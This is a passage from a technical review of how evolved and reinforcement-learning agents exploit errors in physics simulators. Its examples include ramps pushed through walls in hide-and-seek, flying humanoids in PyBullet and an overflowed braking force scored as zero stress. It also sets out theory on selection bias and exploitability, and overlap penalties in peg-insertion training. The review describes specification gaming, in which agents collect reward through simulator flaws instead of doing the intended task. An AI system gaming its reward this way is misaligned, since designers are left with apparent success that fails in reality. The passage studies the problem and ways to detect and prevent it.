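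A later walker may have used a similar fault. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The robot comes from a 2019 programming video by Code Bullet. The public list *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes the movement to a quirk of the Box2D engine, in which one leg clipped into the other and produced "phantom forces". This is plausible, because if the joints hold two legs in an overlap that the contact solver keeps trying to remove, the legs will jitter, and friction with the ground can turn the jitter into travel. But nobody seems to have measured the forces or tried the same gait with a shorter time step, so the cause is reported but not confirmed.

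Self-collision can also crash a simulation without rewarding the learner. *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment* (Frizza, 2026) describes training a robot arm in MuJoCo to pick up a cube. Frizza had earlier made the gripper's contacts very stiff to stop the fingers from sinking into things. Some training runs crashed when infinite or undefined numbers appeared in the simulation. MuJoCo can save the hundred steps before such a crash, and these showed the arm passing into itself. Frizza then ended every episode in which that happened, which helped a lot, but occasional crashes continued. In those crashes, the gripper was squeezing the cube against the robot's base, and the cube shot out at high speed.

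Replacing the gripper's detailed mesh with a plain box made the contacts much better, so Frizza could return the contact settings to their softer defaults. Crashes became very rare. The arm did not exploit the error, because its task was to lift the cube and it earned nothing when the cube flew away. If Frizza had been training the arm to throw, the same squeeze would have looked like a very good throw.

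### Ramps that go through walls

The one physics case in *AI Finds A Way* is a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents by reinforcement learning in MuJoCo. At each time step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The play area contained walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab the loose objects, drag them and lock them in place.

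The seekers learned to climb ramps into the shelters that hiders built from boxes. The hiders usually responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Some hiders instead pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, and it passed through the wall, where no seeker could reach it.

The OpenAI team that built the game attributed this to MuJoCo's contact physics but did not publish a more detailed diagnosis. A hard, steady push may have sunk the ramp past the middle of the soft wall, so that the solver pushed it out of the far side. In a corner, the ramp also touches two walls at once, which gives the solver a harder problem. A solid object passing through a solid wall almost certainly means that the contact calculation failed. The case counts only as reported because nobody identified which part of the calculation failed, and neither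 the original paper nor *AI Finds A Way* describes a fix.

Seekers could also launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to OpenAI's description, which *Specification Gaming Examples* reproduces. This is weaker evidence of a simulator error, since running up a ramp is supposed to carry an agent upward. Showing an error would require comparing the height of the launch with the height that the run-up and the agent's own pushing could produce. No one has published that comparison.

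The best-known behaviour from this game probably comes from a design mistake rather than a simulator error. After about 380 million rounds of training, seekers learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then "surf" the box to the hiders' shelter. Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator, but Baker and colleagues explain that an agent's movement action applies a force to its body whether or not it is touching the ground. If the agent grabs the box underneath it while moving, the box comes too. A person standing on a crate could not do this, because they would have nothing to push against, but the designers gave the agents an external force, and MuJoCo applied that force as specified. A shorter simulation time step would not prevent the surfing. Baker and colleagues also mention it separately from their agents' use of "inaccuracies of the physics simulations".

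In another early strategy, hiders picked up something to hide behind and ran away from the game forever. The designers stopped this by penalizing agents that went too far outside the play area, without needing to change the physics.

### Wall-walkers and escapes

In NERO, a video game released in 2005, players trained teams of robots that evolved during play. Players could put up walls so that the robots would learn to find their way around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls and over the top. Because this happened consistently, it was probably not an accident of one run. Lehman and colleagues attribute it to a little-known bug in Torque, the game's engine, but the published account does not explain what the bug was or how wiggling triggered it. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots went around the walls.

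*Specification Gaming Examples* lists two more escapes, both only reported and very briefly described. In 2015 Jesús Higueras used a genetic algorithm to evolve a creature that would stick to a ceiling, scoring each creature by its average height during the run. One creature instead used a bug in the physics engine to snap out of bounds, which presumably left it higher than any ceiling would have allowed. In 2018 a reinforcement learner playing the video game *Sonic* slipped through the walls of a level to get further right, which earned it more points. *Sonic* has its own collision code and is not a robotics simulator, but the learner exploited the same kind of failure.

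### Robots that fly

On the PyBullet users' forum, tingxfan (2021), in *[Interesting finding] The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, describes training a simulated humanoid with a curiosity reward, which is given for reaching situations the learner has not encountered before. The humanoid learned to fly. Another user in the thread was training a four-legged robot to jump, and it also learned to fly, apparently by using its motors in a way that overcame gravity. A third user complained that a robot took off whenever it began to fall over. That user did not mention any learning, so the robot may have encountered the error without being rewarded for it.

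Sustained flight is strong evidence of a simulator fault, whatever the fault's source. A robot's motors push its parts against one another, so once the robot has left the ground, they can change its posture but not the path of its centre of mass, which should follow the same arc as a thrown stone.

Erwin Coumans, the forum's administrator, replied that the humanoid "can have issues if you are not careful" and listed possible causes: joints hitting their limits, forces or torques that are too large, and too long a time step. He advised reducing the torques and shortening the step. All of these causes fit the theory. Engines commonly treat a joint limit much like a contact, so a strong motor that drives a joint past its limit creates an overlap for the solver to remove, and the removal can add energy. Nobody in the thread said whether the advice worked, so the flying robots remain a reported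 case, though a short experiment could settle the question.

A curiosity reward can lead a learner to exploit almost any simulator error that produces unfamiliar states, but the reward fades as those states become familiar. A jumping reward favors flight specifically, because it rewards height. The humanoid may therefore have flown for a different reason from the quadruped, even if the same fault lifted both.

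### Forces too large to store

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to design a controller for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. An incoming plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the controller varies the pressure on the drums to slow the plane quickly but smoothly. The score favoured low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. The search produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers, though Feldt had expected it to take many generations.

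Feldt found no bug in the search program and then checked the simulator. The controllers were commanding braking forces so large that the number overflowed the memory set aside for it, and the calculation sometimes returned zero. Zero force meant no stress on anyone, so the controller got a perfect score for what would have been a catastrophic landing.

Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but floating-point arithmetic usually turns a number that is too large into infinity. Wrapping round to zero is typical of integers. For example, a 16-bit counter runs from 0 to 65,535 and stores 65,536 as 0. The error may therefore have arisen when the program converted between the two number types. It is also unclear how the plane stopped if the braking force was zero. If the program used the correct force to move the plane and the overflowed one only to judge the stress, the error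 was closer to a scoring bug than to a physics bug. Lehman and colleagues trace the error to the physics simulator's force calculation but do not describe a fix. Feldt later proposed using evolution to find software bugs, which helped to found a research field.

A reinforcement learner has also produced an overflow, but its connection with the reward is much less clear. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained learners on the half-cheetah, a standard MuJoCo test in which a simulated runner has to move right as fast as it can. They used a method called PETS, in which the learner builds a neural-network model of how the runner moves and uses it to plan actions. They automated the tuning of the method's settings, such as the learning rate, and the best learners tuned this way scored about ten times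 as much as ones with settings chosen by experts.

Some of these learners had stopped running and started to cartwheel. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* that a stumble could turn into a successful cartwheel, and that a chain of cartwheels built up far more speed than running. MuJoCo eventually stopped with a warning about undefined, infinite or huge values, after about 40 seconds of simulated time in the log they quote.

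Dividing a learner's return by 1,000 gives the runner's approximate speed, because the reward is essentially forward speed summed over the 1,000 steps of a rollout. The five best learners in one experiment averaged a return of around 50,000, or roughly 50 m/s (180 km/h). Learners that kept to a running gait reached about 10,000, or 10 m/s. At 50 m/s a body covers 25 cm in a 5 ms step, so the simulator is very unlikely to compute its contacts with the ground correctly.

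Zhang and colleagues attribute the crash to a bug that allows the forward speed to rise to infinity, but they do not say where the bug is. The speed may also have another explanation. The task does not require the runner to stay upright, and a rolling body with strong motors and little to slow it down could keep accelerating even in an accurate simulator. The overflow would then be a result of the speed, not its cause. The overflow ended the rollout, so the crash could not have earned any further reward. Rerunning the cartwheel with a much shorter time step would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test. The crash is well documented, but the cartwheel is only a reported case of a learner exploiting a numerical flaw.

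### Look-alikes

Collections of these cases mix simulator errors with behaviour that correct physics allows. For example, Sims scored his first land creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Some added a somersault to keep going. A real fall also produces speed; the middle of a uniform 2 m pole that topples about its foot is moving at nearly 4 m/s when it hits the ground. Sims left the physics unchanged and solved the problem by changing the task, letting each creature settle before scoring began.

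Peter Krcah had similar trouble with creatures bred to jump, which exploited the scoring without needing any simulator error. When the score was the greatest height of the centre of gravity, some creatures grew into motionless towers. Krcah then scored the height of whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some results improved almost tenfold, because creatures with a heavy head on a long pole kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

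*AI Finds A Way* includes a humanoid that learned to travel without using its feet. Sumeet Batra and colleagues were searching for as many different gaits as possible, and they removed the usual rule that ends a rollout when the humanoid's torso drops too low. The humanoid fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air. Dharna and colleagues later group it with hide-and-seek as a case of exploiting bugs in the physics engine, but they mention no such bug in their own account, only the missing rule, and sliding along on one's hips is physically possible.

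In other entries, the model left something out. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the best answer put every atom at the same point. The physicists' formula did not rule this out, so the flaw was a modelling gap rather than an arithmetic error. After they patched the formula, the search found another impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

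A bug in a simulated sensor is harder to classify. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a learner called R2D3 that was supposed to stack two blocks so that one of them stayed in contact with a sensor on the wall. Instead, it learned to press the block against the sensor in a precise way that made the sensor stay on after the block was removed. The description doesn't include enough detail to tell whether the engine was reporting a contact that no longer existed, which would be a contact error, or whether the blocks moved correctly and the fault was in how the environment measured success.

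| Case | Optimizer | Error | Behaviour | Fix | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers | Evolution | Euler integration | Twitching small parts | Patched; details not given | Fixed |
| Cheney's soft robots | Evolution | Long step, late contact with the floor | Vibrating and drifting | More damping, larger bodies, new step rule | Fixed |
| Sims's jumpers | Evolution | Faulty self-collision | Knocking corners together to take off | Patched; details not given | Fixed |
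| NERO robots | Evolution | Bug in the Torque engine | Wiggling up walls | Loophole closed; details not given | Fixed |
| Feldt's aircraft brake | Evolution | Overflow in the force calculation | Braking with enormous force | None recorded | Diagnosed |
| Hide-and-seek hiders | Reinforcement learning | Contact physics | Pushing ramps through a wall | None recorded | Reported |
| Hide-and-seek seekers | Reinforcement learning | Not established | Launching off a ramp at a wall | None recorded | Reported |
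| PyBullet humanoid and quadruped | Reinforcement learning | Not established | Flying | Advice given; result unknown | Reported |
| Half-cheetah | Reinforcement learning | Not established | Cartwheeling until the simulator fails | None recorded | Reported |
| Code Bullet's walker | Not stated | Overlapping legs in Box2D | Sliding on hooked legs | None recorded | Reported |
| Higueras's ceiling creature | Evolution | Bug in the physics engine | Snapping out of bounds | None recorded | Reported |
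| *Sonic* player | Reinforcement learning | Collision code | Slipping through walls | None recorded | Reported |

### Why the cases can't be counted

Every case in the table that anyone traced to an error comes from evolutionary search. This probably reflects record-keeping more than any difference between the two kinds of optimizer, since both are guided only by the score. Lehman and colleagues sought explained cases from the evolutionary community, while most of the reinforcement-learning cases come from captions, a forum thread and a paper on another subject. Anyone who wants to know what reinforcement learners do with a particular flaw must still reason by analogy from evolved creatures or run the experiment.

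The collections can't be used to estimate how common exploits are. Lehman and colleagues describe their selection as a "greatest hits" of what people sent in, and people send in entertaining stories. *Specification Gaming Examples* has about sixty entries, of which roughly ten involve an error in simulated motion or contact. Half of those ten cite Lehman and colleagues, so adding the lists together would count the same cases twice. Estimating a rate would also require the number of training runs in which no exploit appeared, which none of these sources record. The hide-and-seek team, who had watched a great many agents, wrote that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine, but they were counting design mistakes as well.

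The recorded cases also leave out some kinds of flaw. They include energy gained from integrator errors, forces from overlapping bodies, failed walls and overflow, but none involves a square friction limit, creep, or a rebound rule that adds energy. Perhaps learners seldom exploit these flaws, but it is at least as likely that nobody noticed when they did. A robot that flies or a ramp that vanishes through a wall is obvious, whereas a robot with 41% more grip on its diagonal steps looks like a good walker.

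## Why optimizers find simulator errors

Nobody has counted how often exploits occur, but probability theory and several recent theorems give reasons to expect them, and some reason to expect that most are small. The simplest reason to expect exploits is selection, since an engineer who tries many policies in a simulator and keeps the best scorer tends to keep one whose simulated return is too high.

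### The best score is usually too good

A policy's simulated return is its true return plus an error, where the true return is what the policy would earn if the simulator solved its equations exactly. Suppose ten policies are equally good and their errors are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The simulator is right on average, but the policy with the best score is the one with the largest error, which is on average 1.5 standard deviations above zero. With 1,000 policies, the largest error averages 3.2 standard deviations, and with 1,000,000 it averages 4.9. If a standard deviation is worth 20 cm of walking distance, the best of the 1,000,000 policies seems, on average, to walk nearly a metre further than it really would.

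Economists call this effect the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that it can occur even when a model fits its training data very accurately. Correcting the winning policy's score afterwards makes the score more accurate but doesn't improve the policy.

In a real search, some policies are better than others. If the standard deviation of true returns is three times that of the errors, only a tenth of the winner's lead over the average policy comes from error, and the rest is real. If the two standard deviations are equal, half the lead comes from error. Selection therefore does the most harm when the candidates' true returns are similar, as they often are late in training.

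If errors were normally distributed, going from 1,000 candidates to 1,000,000 would raise the expected largest error by only 1.6 standard deviations. Contact errors are more lopsided. Most policies hardly benefit from them, and a few benefit enormously. If one policy in 100,000 triggers a launch caused by overlapping bodies, a search of ten policies has one chance in 10,000 of including one. A search of 1,000 has about one chance in 100, and a search of 1,000,000 will probably include about ten.

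Numerical errors are also easier for a learner to exploit than random noise. A policy that scored well by chance loses its advantage when the learner runs it again, and averaging 100 rollouts cuts the noise to a tenth. A numerical error recurs whenever the same motion does, so averaging reduces the noise but not the error, which makes the extra return easier to detect. Similar policies also tend to have similar errors. Under explicit Euler, for example, slightly faster shaking gains slightly more energy, so a learner can keep increasing its return through small changes.

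A policy can also repeat an error many times within one rollout. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a neural network trained on data to act as a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still get one crucial transition wrong, which a learner can visit repeatedly. For example, a simulator might move a walking robot an extra 5 cm forward whenever it passes through one rare posture. Over 1,000 steps, an ordinary gait that hits the posture once gains 5 cm, but a policy that returns to it every ten steps gains 5 m.

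### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give the selection effect a precise form for robotics. Nobody knows a robot's exact masses, friction and delays, so they treat these values as random and train on several simulators, each with its own draw. If θ is a policy and ξ is one set of physical values, the learner maximizes the average return over n draws:

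Ĵₙ(θ) = [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)] / n

The simulation optimization bias is then

bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)]

where E is an average over the random draws and each maximum is over all policies. The first term is the score that the winning policy gets on its own training simulators. The second is the best average that any one policy could achieve across all possible simulators.

Muratore and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to prove that the bias is never negative. Let θ* be the policy with the best average score across all possible simulators. On any draw, the winning policy scores at least as well as θ*, because θ* was one of the candidates. The first term is the winner's score averaged over all draws and the second is θ*'s, so the first can't be smaller.

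The bias shrinks as the learner trains on more randomly drawn simulators. Suppose there are two equally likely simulators, one slippery and one with good grip. A skating policy scores 10 on the slippery one and 0 on the other, a stamping policy scores 0 and 10, and a cautious walker scores 6 on both. The walker has the best average, 6 compared with 5 for the others. But a learner that trains on a single simulator always finds a policy that scores 10 there, which is 4 above the walker's average, so the bias is 4. With two draws, the learner trains on both simulators half the time and picks the walker. The rest of the time it draws the same simulator twice and finds a policy that scores 10. Its average winning score is 8, so the bias is 2. With three draws the bias is 1.5, and with four it is 1.25.

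Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected winning score never rises as the number of draws grows, though it may fall slowly. In their example, a person in a catapult doesn't know whether they are on Mars or Venus, and adjusts the spring to keep the flight as low as possible. The bias is still about 0.9 m after 30 draws.

The bias measures overfitting to a sample of simulators, not distance from correct physics. If all the simulators share a faulty contact solver, both terms include the fault, and the bias can fall to zero while the policy still exploits it. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues later noted in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) that over-optimism also gets worse when a simulator leaves out physical phenomena.

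In the 2019 experiments, policies trained on a single simulator learned to balance a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart. On real hardware, they failed all but two of the ball trials and every pole trial. Wrong estimates of friction or delay could explain these failures, so the failures support the general point about over-optimism but aren't evidence that the policies exploited numerical flaws.

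### When two simulators must disagree

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by how simulators rank policies. It compares two transition models, which are rules giving the probability of each next state after each action. Here, one can be the simulator as it actually runs, A, and the other an exact solution of the same equations, B. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

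J_A(π) > J_A(π′) and J_B(π′) > J_B(π)

where J is the expected return. If a stamping robot covers 12 m in the simulator but would cover only 2 m under exact physics, and a walker covers 10 m under both, the pair is exploitable. A simulator that adds 10% to every policy's return is not exploitable in this sense, because the ranking stays the same. On the other hand, a reversal counts even if the two policies differ by a millimetre.

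The paper's main theorem applies to any set that contains some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. On such a set, two transition models either rank the policies in the same order or are exploitable, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. This still holds when the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

The proof compares the slopes of the simulated and true returns. Suppose a gait has two settings, stepping rate and stamping force. In the simulator, the return rises by 3 for each unit of stepping rate and by 1 for each unit of force. Under exact physics, it rises by 3 and 0.9. These slopes are nearly the same, but lowering the rate by 0.95 and raising the force by 3 increases the simulated return by 0.15 and reduces the true return by 0.15. Some change will have this effect whenever the slopes are not exactly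 proportional. If the slopes are proportional and the two returns rise together throughout even a small region, it follows from the mathematics of expected return that the two rankings agree everywhere.

Hardly any real simulator could rank every policy exactly as the true solution would, so the theorem suggests that almost all simulators are exploitable. But it assumes finitely many states and actions, and joint angles and torques vary continuously. The theorem also requires that the policy's action probabilities can vary in every direction, which isn't possible for a neural network with far fewer adjustable weights than a robot simulator has states. The slope argument probably still applies, since the slopes for the network's weights would rarely be exactly proportional either, but the paper doesn't prove this.

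For a finite list of policies, the position is less clear. Skalse and colleagues studied the equivalent problem for rewards in 2022 and showed that for almost any finite list there is a different reward that never reverses the ranking of any two policies, although it may turn some preferences into ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that transition models have no such guarantee, using a counterexample with two states and three policies. The first policy earns the reward in both states, the second in neither, and the third in only one. The third policy always ranks between the other two, however the states follow one another, so no transition model can rank them differently.

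The paper describes exploitation as persisting in finite sets, but exploitation is impossible in its counterexample. The counterexample shows only that a finite set is not guaranteed to have a safe model with a different ranking. Which finite sets do have one is still an open question.

### How far small errors can add up

Some reversal is almost unavoidable, so its size matters more than whether it occurs. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how much a policy's return can differ between two transition models. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the smallest bound that holds in every case.

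Suppose that the reward is between 0 and 1 at each step and that both models pay the same reward in the same situation. Let δ be the largest probability, in any situation, that one step turns out differently in the two models. If the same policy runs in both, the chance that the two runs still match after t steps is at least (1 − δ)^t. Once they part, they can differ by at most 1 per step. Summing over a rollout of T steps gives

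difference in return ≤ T − [1 − (1 − δ)^T] / δ

The older version of the lemma adds up δ at every step without noticing that a run can part from its twin only once. It gives a limit of δT(T − 1)/2. For rollouts of 1,000 steps, where the highest possible return is 1,000, the two compare as follows:

| Chance that a step differs | Older limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
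| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 48 |
| 1 in 100 | 4,995 | 900 |

When δ is 1 in 10,000, doubling the rollout from 1,000 to 2,000 steps raises Lobel and Parr's limit almost fourfold, from 48 to 187. This is because a longer rollout has more chances for an error to occur, and an early error can add reward over more steps. The limit applies to each policy separately, so in the 1,000-step rollout, a policy that beats another by less than about 97 in the simulator might really be the worse of the two.

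Lobel and Parr's worst case is a policy that earns full reward forever in one model but sometimes falls into a state that gives no reward in the other. The hide-and-seek ramps were close to this case, because a single failed contact put a ramp permanently out of the seekers' reach.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns the lemma into a "safe horizon". With a discount factor γ, a learner looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99. If a designer is willing to accept reversals of up to ε, none larger can occur as long as this horizon is at most

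H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the simulator error δ is 1 in 10,000 and ε equals the maximum reward for one step, the horizon H is 101 steps, or about two seconds for a policy that acts every 20 ms. The simpler approximation √(ε/δ) gives 100 steps and makes the trade-off easier to see, since reducing the error by a factor of 100 allows a horizon ten times as long.

These limits describe the worst case. For two exploitable pairs of toy models in the paper, the largest measured reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem allowed up to 8.79 and 8.52. The pair with the smaller reversal had the larger δ (0.81 against 0.64), so the location of an error can matter more than its size.

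The lemma has a more serious weakness when applied to physics engines. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) explains that the measure behind δ depends only on whether outcomes coincide, not on how close they are. If a simulator puts a foot 3.2 mm into the floor and the exact answer is 3.1 mm, δ is 1, and the limit on the difference in return is 999 out of a possible 1,000. The lemma therefore gives no useful guarantee for an engine that is slightly wrong at nearly every step.

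Asadi and colleagues measure distance instead. Let Δ be the largest error in one step, and let K be the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states. If both runs use the same actions, the distance between them after n steps is at most

Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

Suppose each step adds an error of 0.01 mm. After 200 steps, or one second at 5 ms per step, the runs can be 0.2 mm apart if K is 0.95, 2 mm apart if K is 1, and 3.5 m apart if K is 1.05. Contact can make K very large, because a foot that just touches the floor and one that just misses it finish the step with very different velocities. The guarantee is therefore weakest where engines make many of their worst errors. A policy that keeps correcting its balance can bring diverging runs back together, but the formula doesn't account for this because it applies only to actions fixed in advance.

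### Whether training reaches an exploit

Even if a simulator misranks two policies, a learner may never move from the better one to the worse one. In the example of the two gait settings, the learner would follow the simulated slope and increase both stepping rate and stamping force, by 3 units of rate for each unit of force, rather than trade rate for force. That step raises the simulated return by 10 and the true return by 9.9, so the learner still improves the true return despite the misranking.

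Once the learner has found the gait with the highest true return, no small change can improve that return, so any slope that remains in the simulated return comes from error. Suppose that moving a distance x away from this gait lowers the true return by 5x², while the error adds 2x to the simulated return. The simulated return then peaks at x = 0.2, where the true return is 0.2 below its maximum. Halving the error's slope would reduce that loss to 0.05. Small, smooth errors should therefore produce slight exploits in most long training runs, and few people would notice them. A dramatic exploit needs either an error that keeps growing, such as Euler's energy gain, or a large reward some distance from ordinary behaviour, such as a launch from overlapping bodies.

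A learner must first find a distant reward by exploring. Suppose an exploit requires several unusual actions in a row, and random exploration picks each one a tenth of the time. A training run of a billion actions will contain about a million sequences of three such actions, but has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing a sequence of ten. If the first few actions earn some reward, the learner can build up the sequence piece by piece, which greatly improves the odds.

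Some exploits give no reward below a threshold. For example, a hand might pass through a wall only if it moves faster than 5 m/s. If a policy aims for 3 m/s and its attempts vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, it gets through about once in 30,000 attempts. A policy that aims for 4 m/s with the same variation gets through about once in 44. Because aiming a little faster succeeds a little more often, the average reward rises gradually with the speed the policy aims for. For the policy aiming for 3 m/s, doubling the standard deviation has the same effect as aiming 1 m/s faster, so a setting that encourages exploration can help a policy find more exploits.

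Limiting a policy's actions can prevent some exploits. A cap on the commanded force, set well below the value that overflowed, would have prevented Feldt's aircraft-brake exploit. Limits on how often a policy acts are less reliable. A policy that chooses an action every 20 ms can command at most 25 oscillations per second, but the 20 rad/s tremble that gained energy under explicit Euler needs only about three. A rate limit strict enough to block that tremble would also block many useful quick movements. A stiff motor can also become unstable between actions, whatever the limit.

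Longer rollouts favour exploits that take time to prepare. For example, an exploit might take three seconds to set up, earn no reward during that time, and then double the normal reward. It would beat ordinary behaviour only in rollouts longer than six seconds. Discounting can make it worse than ordinary behaviour even in an endless rollout. With an action every 20 ms and γ = 0.99, the exploit's discounted return is only 44% of that of ordinary behaviour, because its reward starts 150 actions later. With γ = 0.999, it is 172%. A lower discount factor would discourage this exploit, but it would also discourage legitimate behaviour that takes time to earn reward.

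The gain from an exploit also depends on how much reward the policy already earns without it. If the reward can't exceed 1 per step and a walker already earns 0.95, an exploit can add at most 0.05 per step. A reward for speed with no upper limit leaves much more to gain.

Dann and colleagues prove that, if simulated returns vary smoothly enough with the state, the worst gap between real and simulated return is at most a constant times the return available in a task that has real physics and uses the simulator's error at each step as the reward. The worst gap can therefore be large only if some policy can reach many errors, or large ones. This is only an upper limit, since a policy might collect errors that don't affect the original reward. Dann and colleagues conclude that a simulator needs to be accurate mainly in its "reachable region", the states that near-optimal or adversarial policies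 visit.

Dann and colleagues also trained policies inside learned simulators and tested them in the original MuJoCo environments, which stood in for reality. The policies failed in three of four tasks when a reward-seeking learner had gathered the simulator's data, but came close to the best possible return in all four when an error-seeking learner had gathered it. Both groups of policies used the same training algorithm, so the difference came from the simulators. But the paper reports only the returns in MuJoCo, so we can't tell whether a policy exploited the simulator's errors or simply learned the wrong physics.

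The closest experiments on how the amount of search affects exploitation tested faulty rewards rather than faulty physics. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) varied the size of the policy network, the number of training steps, the precision of the actions and the noise in the observations. Larger networks earned more of the faulty reward and less of the intended one, and the change was sometimes sudden. If simulator errors behave the same way, a larger policy could exploit a flaw that small ones never do, so finding no exploits in a short run with a small network would be weak evidence that a long run with a large one will have none.

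## Training experiments that vary the simulator's contact errors

A training experiment can test directly whether learners exploit contact errors. Ideally, it would train one policy in a simulator with a known error and another in a simulator without it, then run both policies in both simulators. If the first policy scored well only where the error was present, while the second did about equally well in either, the first would have learned an exploit. Few published studies come close to this design, and the two closest both involve a robot putting a peg into a hole. Small errors matter in this task because the gap around the peg may be only half a millimetre, and a misaligned peg can go in if the simulator lets the parts overlap by that much.

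### Discouraging overlap during training

In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot arm to push round and rectangular pegs, 8 to 16 mm across, into holes with 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance. Their simulator, NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, runs on PhysX and took 120 physics steps per second. They regarded some penetration between simulated parts as unavoidable and expected a learner to exploit it. They changed what the policy learned from each rollout and left the contact solver as it was.

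For each rollout, a program sampled 1,000 points on and inside the peg and checked which of them lay inside the solid part of the socket. The depth of the deepest point was the rollout's penetration, d. Tang and colleagues then compared four training rules. The baseline ignored d. The second rule dropped every rollout in which d exceeded 1 mm, so the policy learned nothing from it. The third kept every rollout but multiplied its return by

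1 − tanh(d / s)

where s is a fixed scale. A rollout without overlap keeps its whole return, one with d = s keeps 24% of it, and one with d = 2s keeps 4%. The fourth rule dropped the rollouts above 1 mm and weighted the rest. Tang and colleagues adopted this combination and call the method a simulation-aware policy update.

The weight discourages overlap only while returns are positive, because shrinking a negative return moves it closer to zero and so improves it. The main reward here was minus the logarithm of a small distance, which is positive if the distance is in metres. With a reward such as minus the squared distance to the goal, the same weight would encourage overlap.

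Tang and colleagues tested the trained policies with five random seeds and 1,000 simulated trials per seed. They counted successes with no limit on penetration and with limits of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 mm. The first three rules had success rates below 40% with no limit and with the 0.5 mm limit. The combination had success rates between 84.9% and 87.6% at every limit.

The baseline policy's success rate was poor both with no limit and with a strict one, so it mostly failed to insert the peg at all. If it had been forcing pegs through the socket wall, its success rate would have been high with no limit and much lower with a strict one. The experiment shows that the combined rule helped the policy learn the task, and that the resulting policy seldom relied on deep overlap. It doesn't measure how often a learner exploits overlap when nothing discourages it.

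Neither half of the combination worked alone, which is also odd. Dropping rollouts above 1 mm still lets the policy use an overlap of 0.9 mm, which is more than the clearance. Weighting alone still lets the policy learn from rollouts with badly distorted contact. These weaknesses may explain the result, but Tang and colleagues do not test them, and it could also be due to chance. As they describe the procedure, the five seeds varied the tests but not the training, so the result for each rule may come from a single trained policy. Training runs with identical settings can produce very different policies, so repeating each run several times would show whether the gap is real.

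Tang and colleagues used the same kind of overlap check for training and testing. Abuelsamen (2026), surveying robot-hand research in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, warns against this because a policy can learn to satisfy a measure without having the property it stands for. For example, a policy might learn to produce overlaps between the sampled points, where the check would miss them. This risk matters little for the main comparison, because the combination also did better when all successes were counted, regardless of overlap.

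### How much the overlap rule contributed

The learner had two other aids switched on during these tests. One was a reward based on how closely the peg's whole surface matched its target position. The other was a curriculum that at first let some pegs start partly inserted, then raised the lowest starting height as the policy improved. Without any of the three aids, the success rate was about 12%. Changing one aid at a time gave these results:

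| Training set-up | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| All three aids | 88.6% |
| No overlap rule, or only half of it | Below 40% |
| No curriculum | 66.8% |
| Ordinary curriculum, with starting heights that only rise | 32.4% |
| Reward from 13 reference points on three axes | 54.2% |
| Reward from four reference points on one line | 15.4% |
| Reward from the distance between two sets of surface points | 1.8% |

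A poorly chosen reward therefore did at least as much harm as leaving out the overlap rule, even though the reward is unrelated to errors in the contact solver.

On a real arm, the finished policies fully inserted the part in 100 of 120 trials. Pegs were the hardest, with 46 successes in 60 trials. The other 60 trials used gears and electrical plugs. Most failures came from the part slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole. To help the policies work on hardware, Tang and colleagues had also trained with noisy position readings, removed artificial damping from the simulator, and added each commanded movement to the previous target instead of to the arm's actual position. The last change stops friction and gravity from holding the arm short of its target. The team reports no hardware trials of the other three training rules, so the real-robot results can't show how much the overlap rule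 contributed.

### Training where overlap cannot happen

*Midas* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared policies trained in the Midas simulator with policies trained in PyBullet, using the same learning algorithm and task settings. Midas handles contact the same way as Rigid IPC, so no step ends with bodies overlapping. It adds an energy that rises steeply as two surfaces approach, and it applies continuous collision detection to each proposed movement.

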